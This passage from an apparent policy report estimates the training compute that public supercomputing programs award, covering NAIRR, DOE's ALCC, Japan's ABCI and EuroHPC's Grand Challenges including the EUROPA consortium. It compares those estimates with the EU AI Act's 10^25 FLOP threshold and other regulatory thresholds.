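We can also estimate the mean award by dividing the pilot's computing capacity among its 440 projects. The five H100-class machines could supply about 11.9 million GPU-hours in a year, which is about 27,000 GPU-hours per project, or 3.9 x 10^22 FLOP. This estimate leaves out older chips and the commercial clouds.

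Granted puts the pilot's combined resources at about 3.77 exaflops. If that is a 16-bit speed, a year at 40% utilisation comes to 4.8 x 10^25 FLOP, or 1.1 x 10^23 for each of the 440 projects. This is probably much too high, because NSF also allocates some of the same machines through ACCESS, its general program for scientific computing, and no machine is busy all year. On either estimate, the mean per project is at most about 1% of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the median is probably lower.

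### Partnerships with Nvidia and the new Texas machine

The pilot's Deep Partnerships route pairs selected research teams with a company or a computing center. Each partnership has its own deadlines, length and terms, so the limits described above may not apply.

Granted describes two offers that are much larger than an ordinary project. In one, Nvidia gives teams at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. A DGX server normally has eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours. On H100s, that would be 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP, similar to the sample request for Lonestar6. Since this is a minimum, it is weak evidence of how large the largest award is.

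The other offer comes from NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, the new national machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Granted, the partnership puts selected teams on "thousands of GB200 GPUs". By Nvidia's nominal rating, each has a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 TFLOP/s, so it performs about 3.6 x 10^18 FLOP in an hour at 40% utilisation. A team would need about 2.8 million GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 58 days on 2,000 GPUs.

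This is the one NAIRR route where a 10^25 FLOP run looks physically possible on a single publicly funded machine, but whether a team could complete one also depends on how many days it gets. A partnership could give a team thousands of GPUs for only a few days to test how well its software scales. With 2,000 GPUs for one week, the team could perform about 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, or 12% of the threshold.

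### The Department of Energy's caps

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs faster supercomputers than any on the NAIRR pilot's list, and it does publish caps on requests. Its ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) allocates time on machines at DOE laboratories. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists the most time one project may request on each machine, and DOE does not review pre-proposals that ask for more. The caps are meant to spread the hours fairly among projects.

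The largest caps are 2.0 million node-hours each, on Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. A node-hour on Aurora provides over three times as much training compute as one on Frontier. Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X chips, the model used in Finland's LUMI, and each Aurora node has six Intel Max 1550 chips, the model used in Cambridge's Dawn.

| Machine | Cap (node-hours) | GPUs per node | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at peak | Utilisation needed for 10^25 |
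|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 2,000,000 | 6 Intel Max 1550 | 1.5 x 10^25 | 3.6 x 10^25 | 28% |
| Frontier | 2,000,000 | 4 AMD MI250X | 4.4 x 10^24 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 91% |
| Perlmutter (GPU nodes) | 300,000 | 4 Nvidia A100 | 5.4 x 10^23 | 1.3 x 10^24 | impossible |
| Polaris | 150,000 | 4 Nvidia A100 | 2.7 x 10^23 | 6.7 x 10^23 | impossible |

At 40% utilisation, the Aurora cap exceeds the EU's threshold by about 45%, while the Frontier cap reaches less than half of it. At peak speed both exceed it, but Frontier by only about 10%, and no real training run sustains more than 90% of its chips' peak speed.

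The Aurora result is uncertain because it depends on Intel's nominal rating for the chip and on the team's software running about as well as it would on Nvidia's chips, which most developers know better. At the 32% that the Swiss team achieved in its main Apertus run, the Aurora cap would yield about 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP. At 21%, the figure for repeating that run with realistic overheads, it would fall short, at 7.6 x 10^24.

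A project that spread 2 million node-hours over a year would use about 230 nodes around the clock, or about 2% of Aurora. The program had 16 million node-hours to award on the machine, equivalent to about 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP. That total is more than California's threshold, but it was enough for eight projects of the largest size.

The NAIRR pilot has no cap on research requests, but DOE's caps still allow far more compute than an ordinary NAIRR project could get from any government-funded machine in the pilot.

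### How ABCI uses points and reservations

ABCI users pay for computing with points obtained in advance. Most of the AI research relevant here falls under a discounted category, Development Acceleration Use. According to ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use*, the work must involve advanced AI, and the user must agree to make a project description and an annual results report public. Universities, public institutes and non-profits in Japan qualify. A for-profit company needs a publicly funded project, although in fiscal 2024 smaller companies could qualify without one.

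In this category, reserving a node of eight H200s for a day uses 270 points in fiscal 2026. Reserved time uses one and a half times as many points as ordinary time, so an ordinary node-hour uses 7.5 points, or a little under one point per GPU-hour.

A user can run work on ABCI 3.0 in two main ways. The first is to submit a batch job and wait in a queue for free nodes. According to the *Job Execution* section of ABCI's user guide, a batch job can use up to 128 nodes for up to a week. The largest possible job therefore uses 21,504 node-hours, or 172,032 GPU-hours, which converts to about 2.4 x 10^23 FLOP. The group can submit another job when one finishes, but a developer who saved the model at the end of each job and continued from there would need 41 full-size jobs in a row to reach 10^25 FLOP. That would take more than nine months, not counting time in the queue.

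Queues can be long. A sample status screen in the guide, from February 2026, shows no vacant nodes and 764 of the 766 nodes fully occupied or unavailable.

The second way is to reserve nodes in advance. One reservation can ordinarily cover up to 10,752 node-hours, which is 86,016 GPU-hours or about 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP. This is just above the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Demand in 2025 was much higher than expected, so the operator halved the limit to 5,376 node-hours from 28 October, according to ABCI's *Notice Regarding Changes to the Number of Reservation Nodes* (2025). The reduced limit is about 6.1 x 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

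According to the notice, the cut would end by 30 March 2026, but an August 2026 copy of the user guide still gives the lower limit. The guide also allows each group to reserve at most 32 nodes at once, for up to 60 days. A group that reserved all 32 would use up its 5,376 node-hours in a week.

These limits apply to what users can book for themselves, and the operator seems to make larger reservations. Another sample screen in the guide lists two reservations with node limits of 204 and 191. The guide doesn't say who held them or for how long, and the screen may be an old or altered example. If it is real, the two reservations together covered about half of the machine. A single project with 191 nodes would need just over six months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

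### When the points run out

Job and reservation limits control how fast a group can use its time, and the number of points it has controls the total. The operator has restricted points more tightly when the machine is busy.

In August 2025, demand exceeded supply, and ABCI (2025) limited new groups to 2,000 points, including groups renewing their registration from the previous year. At 7.5 points per node-hour, that covers about 267 node-hours, or 2,100 GPU-hours. This is 3.0 x 10^21 FLOP, less than half of EuroHPC's smallest fixed award. Established groups that wanted larger additions had to have used more than half of their total points, counting the new ones. For example, a group that had received 20,000 points and used 15,000 could get up to 10,000 more.

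A group that used all 30,000 points in that example would get about 32,000 GPU-hours, or 4.6 x 10^22 FLOP. A 10^25 FLOP run in the ordinary queue would take about 6.6 million points.

ABCI stopped issuing points for fiscal 2025 on 30 September, six months before the year ended, and suggested that users who still needed computing time try Japanese cloud companies (ABCI, 2025). The following April, it announced that it would again limit the points users could apply for, with details to follow (ABCI, 2026). By 30 October 2026, it had posted a notice ending the issue of points for fiscal 2026.

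ABCI does have ceilings, but they change with demand during the year. In August 2025 the limit for a new group was 2,000 points, and a few weeks later no group could get any points. Readers could not tell from either rule how many points the largest existing groups already held.

### ABCI's earlier programs for large models

ABCI has also run special programs for developers whose work wouldn't fit within the normal limits. These programs are a better guide to large awards because they specify nodes and days.

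According to ABCI's call for applications, its 2023 program for building language models let a project reserve 30 to 80 nodes for up to 60 days. Each node had eight A100s, so the largest possible award was 921,600 GPU-hours, or about 4.1 x 10^23 FLOP, which is 4% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Users had to pay for the whole award in points, as they did in the following year's program.

In 2024, the operator widened the program to other kinds of generative models and offered 120 nodes for up to 140 days. An expert committee judged proposals on academic or social impact, public value, and whether the plan was realistic. The committee could change the number of nodes or days before accepting a project. The page for ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program* lists the nodes and days awarded to each of the six winners, so we can calculate the compute in each award.

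| Organisation and project | Nodes | Days | A100 GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST, Japanese language model | 36 | 140 | 967,680 | 4.3 x 10^23 | 4.3% |
| NICT, Japanese training data and pre-training settings | 32 | 100 | 614,400 | 2.8 x 10^23 | 2.8% |
| ELYZA, Japanese language model | 40 | 70 | 537,600 | 2.4 x 10^23 | 2.4% |
| AIST, speech and audio model | 20 | 70 | 268,800 | 1.2 x 10^23 | 1.2% |
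| AIST, image generator | 40 | 21 | 161,280 | 7.2 x 10^22 | 0.7% |
| RIKEN, model for scientific research | 2 | 140 | 53,760 | 2.4 x 10^22 | 0.2% |

NICT is Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, RIKEN is a large public research institute, and ELYZA is an AI company. The median award was about 403,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 x 10^23 FLOP. These awards went to unusually large projects, so the median for all ABCI users must be far lower.

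The six projects together received about 2.6 million GPU-hours, or 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP. A single project using all 120 nodes for all 140 days would have reached about 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP, so no award under this program on the old A100 machine could have come near the EU's threshold.

Four of the six awards converted to more than 10^23 FLOP. The AIST language model project continued the pre-training of an existing model, so its status under the EU's one-third rule would depend partly on how much compute was used to train the original model.

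Public institutions also paid less than companies. The program charged ELYZA nine points per node-hour, or about 605,000 points for its 70 days, and charged the institutes six. At those prices a large award is a significant expense, a restraint that the free American and European programs mostly lack.

### Models trained on ABCI 3.0

ABCI 3.0 lets the same institutions train much larger models. NICT's report on its use of the machine in fiscal 2025, *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, describes building a Japanese language model with 208 billion parameters from scratch. NICT prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese text for pre-training.

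These figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. A Japanese character usually takes three bytes, and a token usually covers one or two characters, so 12 terabytes is about 2 to 4 trillion tokens. If the model used all of its parameters for every token and was trained on the text once, the architecture formula gives 2.5 x 10^24 to 5 x 10^24 FLOP. At the standard rate, that would take 1.8 to 3.5 million H200 hours.

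The estimate would be much too high if the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, and too low if training repeated the text. NICT may also have done part of the work on other machines. If the estimate is about right, a project in ABCI's ordinary discounted category used roughly ten times the compute of NICT's 2024 award and reached a quarter to a half of the EU's threshold. It would also have passed the compute level above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training.

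The National Institute of Informatics trained smaller models on ABCI 3.0 in the same year and released them openly, as it reports in *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*. Its LLM-jp-4 series includes an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion parameters active for each token. The institute used about 11.7 trillion tokens. If the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, it took about 5.6 x 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 400,000 H200 hours. The mixture-of-experts model would have taken less than half as much, despite having four times as many parameters.

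Both projects suggest that large awards on ABCI 3.0 easily exceed the 10^23 threshold. They also show that an outsider can estimate a project's training compute without knowing its award, if the developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data.

### The 2026 program for frontier models

In fiscal 2026, ABCI's operator added the Frontier AI Development Support Program for what it calls frontier AI, meaning models with advanced reasoning and general-purpose abilities. ABCI's *Advance Notice* says the program is for long-term development and that short or experimental projects should not apply. Only users who qualify for the discounted category can take part, and they get another 15% off, so a node costs 229.5 points a day.

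The notice sets a minimum project size but no maximum. A project must reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 consecutive days, in principle between 1 July 2026 and 30 March 2027. The smallest qualifying project therefore receives 552,960 H200 hours, which converts to about 7.9 x 10^23 FLOP, and uses about 661,000 points.

That minimum provides almost twice the training compute of the largest award in the 2024 program, in far fewer GPU-hours. A project of this size that trained only one model would easily pass the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models and come within about 20% of 10^24, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

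To reach 10^25 FLOP, a project would have to reserve about 134 nodes, or 17% of the 766 nodes in ABCI 3.0, for the program's whole 273-day window. One node can supply 52,416 GPU-hours in that time, and 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.0 million GPU-hours at the standard rate.

| Nodes | Days | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (minimum) | 90 (minimum) | 552,960 | 7.9 x 10^23 | 7.9% |
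| 32 | 273 | 1,677,312 | 2.4 x 10^24 | 24% |
| 64 | 273 | 3,354,624 | 4.8 x 10^24 | 48% |
| 134 | 273 | 7,023,744 | 1.0 x 10^25 | 100% |
| 406 | 90 | 7,015,680 | 1.0 x 10^25 | 100% |

A project with DeepSeek-V3's 33% utilisation would need about 162 nodes. One that began later would also need more nodes, and a 90-day project would need over half of the machine. The notice also warns that the operator may limit the chips' power to keep the system stable and won't compensate users if it does. Chips usually run more slowly with less power, so these limits would reduce total compute further.

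A 10^25 run would also need about 8.4 million points even with the discount, thousands of times the 2,000 that a new group could get in August 2025. The operator would have to relax its ordinary reservation rules too, as it must for every project in this program, because even the program's minimum exceeds the ordinary limits of 60 days and 5,376 node-hours.

The 64-node row in the table matters because the user guide currently limits reservations to 64 nodes at once across the whole system. If the operator applied that limit to the frontier program, only two minimum-size projects would fit at a time, and a single project with all 64 nodes would reach less than half of the EU's threshold. Under the normal limit of 640 nodes, a 134-node reservation would fit. The notice doesn't specify whether the limit covers the program or whether the program's nodes are separate.

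A frontier project on ABCI would therefore be easy for the operator to notice, because it would involve at least 256 GPUs in continuous use for three months, a reservation outside the normal rules and a charge of hundreds of thousands of points. Outsiders will learn less, because ABCI's list of what it publishes includes each project's name, a summary, the organisation, the person responsible and the public version of the results report, but not the number of node-hours used. Users in the discounted category must submit the report by 30 April after the fiscal year ends, so reports on the program's first projects are due by 30 April 2027.

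## EuroHPC awards meant to train one large model

EuroHPC has also awarded computing time as prizes in two competitions, one in 2024 and one in 2026. On the ordinary routes, a company or research group decides what it wants to do and requests the hours it needs. In the competitions, the organisers set the number of hours in advance and required winners to use them to build a large general-purpose model. The 2024 competition had four winners and the 2026 competition had one.

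A prize is easier to compare with a training threshold than an ordinary award of the same size, because the winner has promised to train one large model. A research group with 2 million ordinary GPU-hours might divide them among hundreds of small runs. Even for a prize, converting GPU-hours to compute gives only an upper limit on the model's training compute.

### The 2024 prizes

AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that runs AI competitions, launched the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023. Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre that hosts Leonardo, published the terms in *“Large AI Grand Challenge” Apply now!*. Up to two winners would use LUMI and up to two Leonardo. Each would receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours to develop its model over the following 12 months.

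Only small and medium-sized EU companies with experience of large models could enter. AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge* states that consortia and universities were not eligible, and that a company could enter once for each machine but win only one prize. Entrants had to plan to train a language model with more than 30 billion parameters from scratch, according to Data Phoenix.

The organisers chose four companies from 94 proposals. LUMI lists them as Lingua Custodia of France, which works on language software for finance; Unbabel of Portugal, a translation company; Tilde of Latvia, which specialises in Baltic and Slavic languages; and Textgain of Belgium, which analyses hate speech. The organisers expected the companies either to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings.

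Some accounts give the total prize as 8 million GPU-hours and others as 8.8 million. Four prizes of 2 million hours make 8 million. The Next Web's *EU awards €1M and 8 million supercomputing hours to 4 AI startups* explains the rest, although it credits the four winners with 8.8 million hours itself. EuroHPC also gave 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 to a fifth entrant, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. The four winners therefore shared 8 million hours, and all five companies received 8.8 million. (EuroLingua-GPT's award of 8.8 million hours in the same year was a separate one.)

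The awards convert as follows:

| Award | Chip | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at peak | Share of 10^25 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI prize | AMD MI250X | 2,000,000 | 1.1 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 11% |
| Leonardo prize | Nvidia A100 | 2,000,000 | 9.0 x 10^23 | 2.2 x 10^24 | 9% |
| Multiverse's award on MareNostrum 5 | Nvidia H100 | 800,000 | 1.1 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 11% |

Multiverse did not win, but its award provided as much training compute as a LUMI prize and more than a Leonardo prize, because its chips were faster. If two winners used each machine, the five awards total about 5 x 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

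*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) puts the LUMI prize at 2.8 x 10^24 FLOP, calculated at peak speed with no deduction for utilisation. That is slightly more than the paper's figure of 2.6 x 10^24 for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. At 40% utilisation, the prize would provide less than half of GPT-3.5's training compute.

At the standard rate, the LUMI prize is about 10% above the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, and the Leonardo prize is about 10% below it. Both differences are well within the error of the estimate.

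### What Tilde trained with its prize

Tilde used its 2 million hours on LUMI to train TildeOpen, a model for European languages with a focus on smaller ones. TildeOpen is a dense model with 30 billion parameters, according to its Hugging Face model card (Tilde), so training used all of its parameters for every token. It had trained on 2 trillion tokens by July 2025, according to Tilde's *Notes from the Lab* (2025). The architecture formula gives 6 x 30 billion x 2 trillion, or 3.6 x 10^23 FLOP.

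The model's training compute is about a third of what the prize would provide at the standard rate, and 13% of what the chips could have delivered at peak. It is nearly four times the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Converting the prize at the standard rate and assuming it all went into the model would overestimate the training compute by a factor of about three.

Part of the gap may come from how LUMI's users count GPUs. *FinGPT* (2023) notes that each MI250X contains two separate processors, so a server with four of them can be said to have eight GPUs. If each processor counted as one GPU, the prize would be worth only 5.5 x 10^23 FLOP, and TildeOpen would have used about two-thirds of it. This reading is less likely, since *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by another team on LUMI, counts each MI250X as one GPU, equating 8,800 GPUs with 17,600 of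 the smaller processors. The rest probably comes from experiments, restarts and ordinary inefficiency.

After Tilde won the prize, EuroHPC gave it another 140,000 GPU-hours on LUMI to train the model to follow instructions, and 1.2 million on JUPITER to adapt it for uses such as company search tools. Because JUPITER's chips are much faster, the JUPITER award converts to about 1.7 x 10^24 FLOP, more than the prize. The prize and the two later awards total about 2.9 x 10^24 FLOP. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) also acknowledges money from Latvia's recovery plan.

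*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 1.4 million H100 hours for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.1 trillion tokens. By the architecture formula, that run took about 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, so a LUMI prize could just about cover an Olmo-sized run if the winner spent nearly every hour on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million H100 hours, which is almost the same number of GPU-hours as the prize but about 2.7 times the prize's compute at the standard rate.

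The prizes were only somewhat larger than some other awards on the same machine. In May 2025, the OpenEuroLLM consortium announced an award of 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for one year through a Finnish call for very large projects (OpenEuroLLM (2025)). That is about 8.3 x 10^23 FLOP, three-quarters of a LUMI prize.

### The 2026 Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The second competition, which the Commission opened in February 2026 with EuroHPC and AI-BOOST, had a single winner and a much more ambitious goal. The winner must build a model with "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). It receives up to 2.5% of overall EuroHPC computing capacity for one year, on one or more AI-optimised supercomputers.

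According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a private company had to lead each application, although academic partners could join. Applicants had to be established in the EU, be under EU control, and have a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. The winner must comply with the AI Act and publish the model's weights and architecture. Unlike the 2024 competition, this one was open to consortia and large companies.

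On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, formerly iGenius, sells AI to banks, governments and other regulated organisations. It had already developed models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

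Domyn's partner is Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation. In October, 葉 (2026) reported in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* that two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS, are members of the consortium. By then the plan was to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027. In June, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, had said the company would train the model from scratch and release it within a year, according to Marchandon in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*.

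### What 2.5% of EuroHPC could mean

The organisers stated the 2024 prizes in GPU-hours but the 2026 prize only as a percentage. The announcements from the Commission, EuroHPC JU and the winner give no figure in hours, so we have to estimate it from the machines.

The speeds EuroHPC publishes for its supercomputers can't be used directly. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* gives JUPITER's peak as 1,226 petaflops, or about 1.2 x 10^18 FLOP/s. That is a 64-bit speed, and the machine is almost 20 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic. The table below instead multiplies the number of GPUs in each machine by the chip's 16-bit peak.

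| System | Chip | GPUs | Peak 16-bit speed (10^18 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 | 23.8 |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | Nvidia H100 | 4,480 | 4.4 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | Nvidia A100 | about 13,800 | 4.3 |
| LUMI (Finland) | AMD MI250X | about 10,200 | 3.9 |
| Five smaller machines | Mostly Nvidia A100 | about 1,800 | 0.6 |
| Total | | about 54,300 | 37.0 |

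The five smaller machines are MeluXina, Karolina, Vega, Deucalion and the GPU extension of Discoverer. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* states that 8,800 GPUs were 86% of LUMI in 2023, and LUMI's count is calculated from that. The counts for JUPITER, Leonardo and the smaller machines are rounded nominal figures. JUPITER provides almost two-thirds of the total, so a 10% error in its count would change the total by about 6%.

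The table leaves out Arrhenius in Sweden, Daedalus in Greece and Alice Recoque in France, which were new or unfinished when the competition opened. EuroHPC JU's March 2026 slides, *High-Performance Computing*, show several machines still undergoing acceptance tests, being installed or under contract.

If the percentage applies to all the time on these machines, the calculation is:

1. 2.5% of 3.7 x 10^19 FLOP/s is 9.3 x 10^17 FLOP/s.
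2. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the prize is worth 2.9 x 10^25 FLOP at peak speed.
3. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, or 17% above the EU's threshold.

However, EuroHPC allocates only part of that time: roughly half of the hours on the four largest machines and about a third on the smaller ones, in line with the EU's contribution to their cost. The countries and institutions that host the machines allocate the rest. If the prize is 2.5% of EuroHPC's share, it comes to about 5.8 x 10^24 FLOP, or 58% of the threshold.

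The prize alone could take a model past 10^25 FLOP only if the larger estimate is right. Domyn (2026) describes the prize as up to 2.5% of "the entire EuroHPC supercomputing capacity", which fits that estimate, as does the Commission's word "overall". EuroHPC could provide that much, since 2.5% of the whole network is about 5% of the time that EuroHPC itself allocates. But funding bodies usually state grants as a share of what they have to give, so the smaller estimate is also plausible.

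It is also unclear whether capacity means speed, as both estimates assume, or GPU-hours. If the organisers calculated 2.5% of the GPU-hours, the training compute awarded would depend on which machine the consortium used, because a GPU-hour on JUPITER would count the same as one on Leonardo but provide about three times as much training compute. All the results below assume 40% utilisation.

| What the 2.5% applies to | Machine used | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
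|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, all machine time | Any | 1.2 x 10^25 | 117% |
| Speed, EuroHPC's time only | Any | 5.8 x 10^24 | 58% |
| GPU-hours, all machine time (11.9 million) | JUPITER | 1.7 x 10^25 | 169% |
| GPU-hours, all machine time (11.9 million) | Leonardo | 5.3 x 10^24 | 53% |
| GPU-hours, EuroHPC's time only (5.9 million) | JUPITER | 8.4 x 10^24 | 84% |
| GPU-hours, EuroHPC's time only (5.9 million) | Leonardo | 2.6 x 10^24 | 26% |

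These figures are maximums, because the prize is "up to" 2.5%. Reaching them also requires the consortium's software to use the hardware efficiently. On the reading that gives 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, a run would have to average 34% of peak speed for the whole year to reach the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 achieved 33%, and the main Apertus run achieved 32%. Counting failures and other overheads, Apertus averaged 21%, and at that rate the prize would provide about 6 x 10^24 FLOP.

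The capacity may also change during the year. EuroHPC JU predicts in its slides that Europe's AI computing capacity will grow fivefold as new machines arrive, and 2.5% of a network five times larger would provide about 6 x 10^25 FLOP. Most of this growth will come too late for EUROPA. LUMI-AI, the replacement for LUMI, is due in the second half of 2027 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*).

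Domyn calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever granted. It is very large, but comparable to the biggest awards on the ordinary routes. The larger of the two speed-based estimates puts it at about 8.2 million H100-class GPU-hours, slightly less than the 8.8 million EuroLingua-GPT received through the Extreme Scale route in 2024. The smaller estimate is about 4.1 million, almost exactly what one company could use in a year on MareNostrum 5 under the Large Scale route's monthly limit.

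### How much compute the model needs

A model with 500 billion parameters could need much more or much less compute than the prize provides, depending on its design. The Commission encouraged mixture-of-experts models, and Cineca's version of the rules sets a minimum of 400 billion parameters but doesn't specify how many must be active for each token.

Domyn's latest small model, Domyn Edge, gives an idea of how much text the company can train on. Released in October 2026, it has 4 billion parameters, and Domyn trained it on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, according to 葉. That run took about 3.1 x 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 700,000 A100 hours. The table applies the architecture formula to a model with 500 billion parameters and the same number of tokens.

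| Share of parameters active per token | Active parameters | Training FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (dense model) | 500 billion | 3.9 x 10^25 | 390% |
| 25% | 125 billion | 9.8 x 10^24 | 98% |
| 6% | 30 billion | 2.3 x 10^24 | 23% |

The prize alone would not provide enough compute to train the dense model, which would take more FLOP than 2.5% of the whole network could deliver in a year at peak speed. The consortium would have to use far fewer tokens or add computing time from elsewhere.

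The last row is closer to current practice. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion (about 6%) are active. Training a EUROPA model with a similar design would take about 1.6 million H100-class GPU-hours at the standard rate and stay well below the EU's threshold. On either speed-based estimate, the run would leave most of the prize for experiments, further training and failed runs. But if the prize is 2.5% of EuroHPC's own GPU-hours and the consortium uses Leonardo, the run would take nearly 90% of it.

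EUROPA could therefore meet the competition's size requirement without coming near 10^25 FLOP. It could also pass that level with a modest design change, such as using 150 billion active parameters, or 70 billion with twice as many tokens. Covering 24 languages gives the consortium a reason to use more data than an English-only developer would.

### Domyn's own supercomputer

Domyn also has access to a large private machine, its Colosseum supercomputer in southern Italy. Colosseum consists of 80 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems with 72 GPUs each, or 5,760 GPUs in total. In August 2026, Domyn raised about $1.1 billion to expand Colosseum, roughly 90% of it as debt, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*.

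Colosseum would peak at about 1.4 x 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly 40% of the speed of the nine EuroHPC machines combined. Domyn rates it at 115 exaflops, three times the EuroHPC total, but that rating is almost certainly for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more to run finished models than to train them. Divided among 5,760 GPUs, it comes to 20,000 TFLOP/s per chip, eight times the chip's nominal 16-bit speed.

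At 40% utilisation, all of Colosseum would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. Over a year it could provide about 1.8 x 10^26 FLOP, which is more than California's threshold and about 15 times the larger speed-based estimate of the prize.

It is unclear whether EUROPA will use Colosseum, Domyn's 5,760-chip cluster. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that the consortium can draw on the cluster in addition to its EuroHPC time. But Sharka told Reuters that Europe already has what it needs in the EuroHPC network, because training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) makes the same distinction between training and serving. These statements suggest that Domyn sees the public machines as sufficient for training, but they don't rule out using Colosseum as well.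 Stanciuc describes Colosseum as running, while Trabucchi, in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, describes it as still in development.

Domyn has other uses for Colosseum, including work for its customers, and it has to repay the debt. But even a tenth of the machine for a year would provide about 1.8 x 10^25 FLOP, none of which would appear in EuroHPC's records of the prize.

### If the model passes 10^25 FLOP

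Under the AI Act, a EUROPA model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to have systemic risk, and its provider would have the notification, testing, incident-reporting and security duties described earlier. The provider would probably be Domyn, because the Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider. The FLOP total would include the work on both EuroHPC's machines and Colosseum.

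Domyn has signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, according to Trabucchi, and the competition already requires compliance with the AI Act. Releasing the model openly would not exempt the company from any of the systemic-risk duties.

It would be awkward for Domyn to contest a systemic-risk classification by arguing that its model lags behind the most advanced ones, since it won the competition by promising a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems. The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk for its capabilities, whatever its training compute. If EUROPA performs as promised, it could therefore face the duties for systemic-risk models even with an efficient design that uses a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

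The notification would also be unusual. Domyn would have to notify the Commission, which chose the project and helped arrange its computing time. The notification would be due long before the planned release in 2027 because the two-week deadline runs from the estimate made before pre-training.

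## Do small awards show that no frontier training takes place?

Most public awards are far too small for a frontier training run, so it is tempting to conclude from their size alone that public programs don't pay for frontier training. The full argument has four premises:

1. A project cannot use more compute than its award provides.
2. Every award provides less compute than the training threshold.
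3. A team trains one model on one award.
4. Training below the threshold is not frontier training.

If all four premises are true, no project can reach the threshold, so no model trained in a project can reach it or be a frontier model. An inspector could then clear an entire program by reading its award letters. But every premise has exceptions, and some exceptions matter much more than others.

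### Can a project use more than its award?

Users normally can't use more compute than they were awarded. ABCI deducts points for every job, and UKRI sets usage quotas for the winners of its 2026 open access call. But some awards grow after a project starts. Gateway and Rapid Access projects in the UK can get 50% more hours, and NAIRR projects can apply for a supplement. An inspector therefore needs the final total, which may be higher than the figure in the original award letter.

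However, ceilings restrict applicants, not the organisation that operates the machine. An operator can run its own work, or reserve servers for somebody else, outside the published rules. For example, the Swiss centre CSCS, which operates Alps, helped to build Apertus, whose main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, more than the ceiling on any UK or EuroHPC AI route. AIST, which operates ABCI, won the largest award in ABCI's 2024 program for generative models. That award was within the program's limits, but an operator that sets the limits can also change them.

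EuroHPC's ceilings also leave out the hours that host countries and institutions allocate under their own rules.

The table shows how long each machine would take to reach the two main legal thresholds if its operator gave every GPU to one training run. It assumes 40% utilisation of each machine's own chips.

| Machine | GPUs | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 | 12 | 120 |
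| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,128 | 48 | 480 |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 54 | 540 |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 4,480 | 65 | 650 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | about 13,800 | 67 | 670 |
| LUMI (Finland) | about 10,200 | 75 | 750 |
| Vista (US) | 608 | 480 | 4,800 |

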